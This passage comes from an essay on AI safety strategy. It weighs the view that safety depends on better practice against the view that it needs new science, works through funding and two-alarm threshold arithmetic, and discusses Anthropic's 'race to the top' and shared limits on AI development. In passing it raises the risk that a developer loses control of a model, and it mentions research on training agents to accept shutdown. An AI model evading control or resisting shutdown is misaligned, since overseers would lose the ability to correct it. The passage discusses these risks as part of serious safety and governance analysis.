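Researchers also disagree about whether safety mainly requires new knowledge. In his second essay on pacing, in November 2026, Amodei argued that how developers build AI and how societies govern it largely determine the danger, and that the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without much argument. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse and that, for today's systems, safeguards solve most of the problems in practice, but he doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

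Where money should go depends on whether the main problem is execution or missing science. If it is execution, companies need better security, more thorough audits and staff with the authority to stop a release. If the science is missing, a company could follow every procedure perfectly and still lose control of its model, because none yet exists for the hardest part.

A safe outcome requires a method that works and a developer who applies it properly. Suppose two funders both think developers will apply a method properly 60% of the time. The first puts the chance that an adequate method will exist at 95%, and therefore the chance of a safe outcome at 57%. The second puts these chances at 20% and 12%. Raising the rate of proper application from 60% to 90% would add 28.5 percentage points to the chance of a safe outcome by the first funder's estimate and 6 by the second's. Research that halved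 the chance of having no adequate method would add only 1.5 points by the first's estimate but 24 by the second's. So the first has good reason to fund work on application and the second to fund research on methods, though each can see why the other's project would help.

The evidence so far gives some support to both applying existing methods and developing new science. The 2026 Singapore Consensus concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. It also concludes that current science does not adequately cover some severe risks. Most incidents so far have involved systems that people could still stop, so they are better evidence about how well developers apply today's methods than about how to control much more capable AI. Investigators could record whether a known method would have prevented each serious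 incident. If the share that no known method would have prevented rose as models improved, the case for new science would be stronger.

Part of the dispute may be about what "the right choices" means. The phrase could mean running a careful laboratory, or it could include not building a system until someone knows how to control it. People who think the science is missing would accept the second meaning, and Amodei now wants to slow frontier AI development. He and they still disagree about what Anthropic should do in the meantime. Its strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is to stay among the leaders and show that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes that idea, but thinks that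 even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate" and that Anthropic's progress encourages others to race towards superintelligence too.

### Choices that need one answer

Dividing effort works for most research because one team's choice of approach doesn't limit what other teams can do. Some researchers can look for features inside a model while others write specifications for it and a third group trains small agents to accept shutdown. If one approach fails, work on the others can continue.

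Other choices bind everyone, including those who disagree. Once a company publishes a powerful model's weights, waiting is no longer possible, even if later evidence supports it. Ines and Omar can run different experiments on a model, but one can't keep it private if the other releases it. A shared limit on AI development also requires a single choice, because every company has to use the same measure. If each company could choose between perplexity and some other measure, it would probably choose the one that let it continue for longest.

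Even then, people could use two measures and require companies to slow down when either one passes its limit, or only when both do. Suppose each measure detects 80% of dangerous advances and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires only one alarm catches 96% of dangerous advances but gives a false alarm 19% of the time. A rule that requires both catches only 64%, with false alarms 1% of the time. The companies would still have to agree on one of these rules, and people who fear delay more than danger will prefer the one that requires both alarms.

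Until the companies have to decide, different teams could test in parallel how easily a developer can manipulate each measure and how well it predicts dangerous behaviour. The companies would need to set a date for choosing the rule and say in advance who will choose it if they still disagree. Without a deadline, any company that prefers no limit can keep asking for more research.
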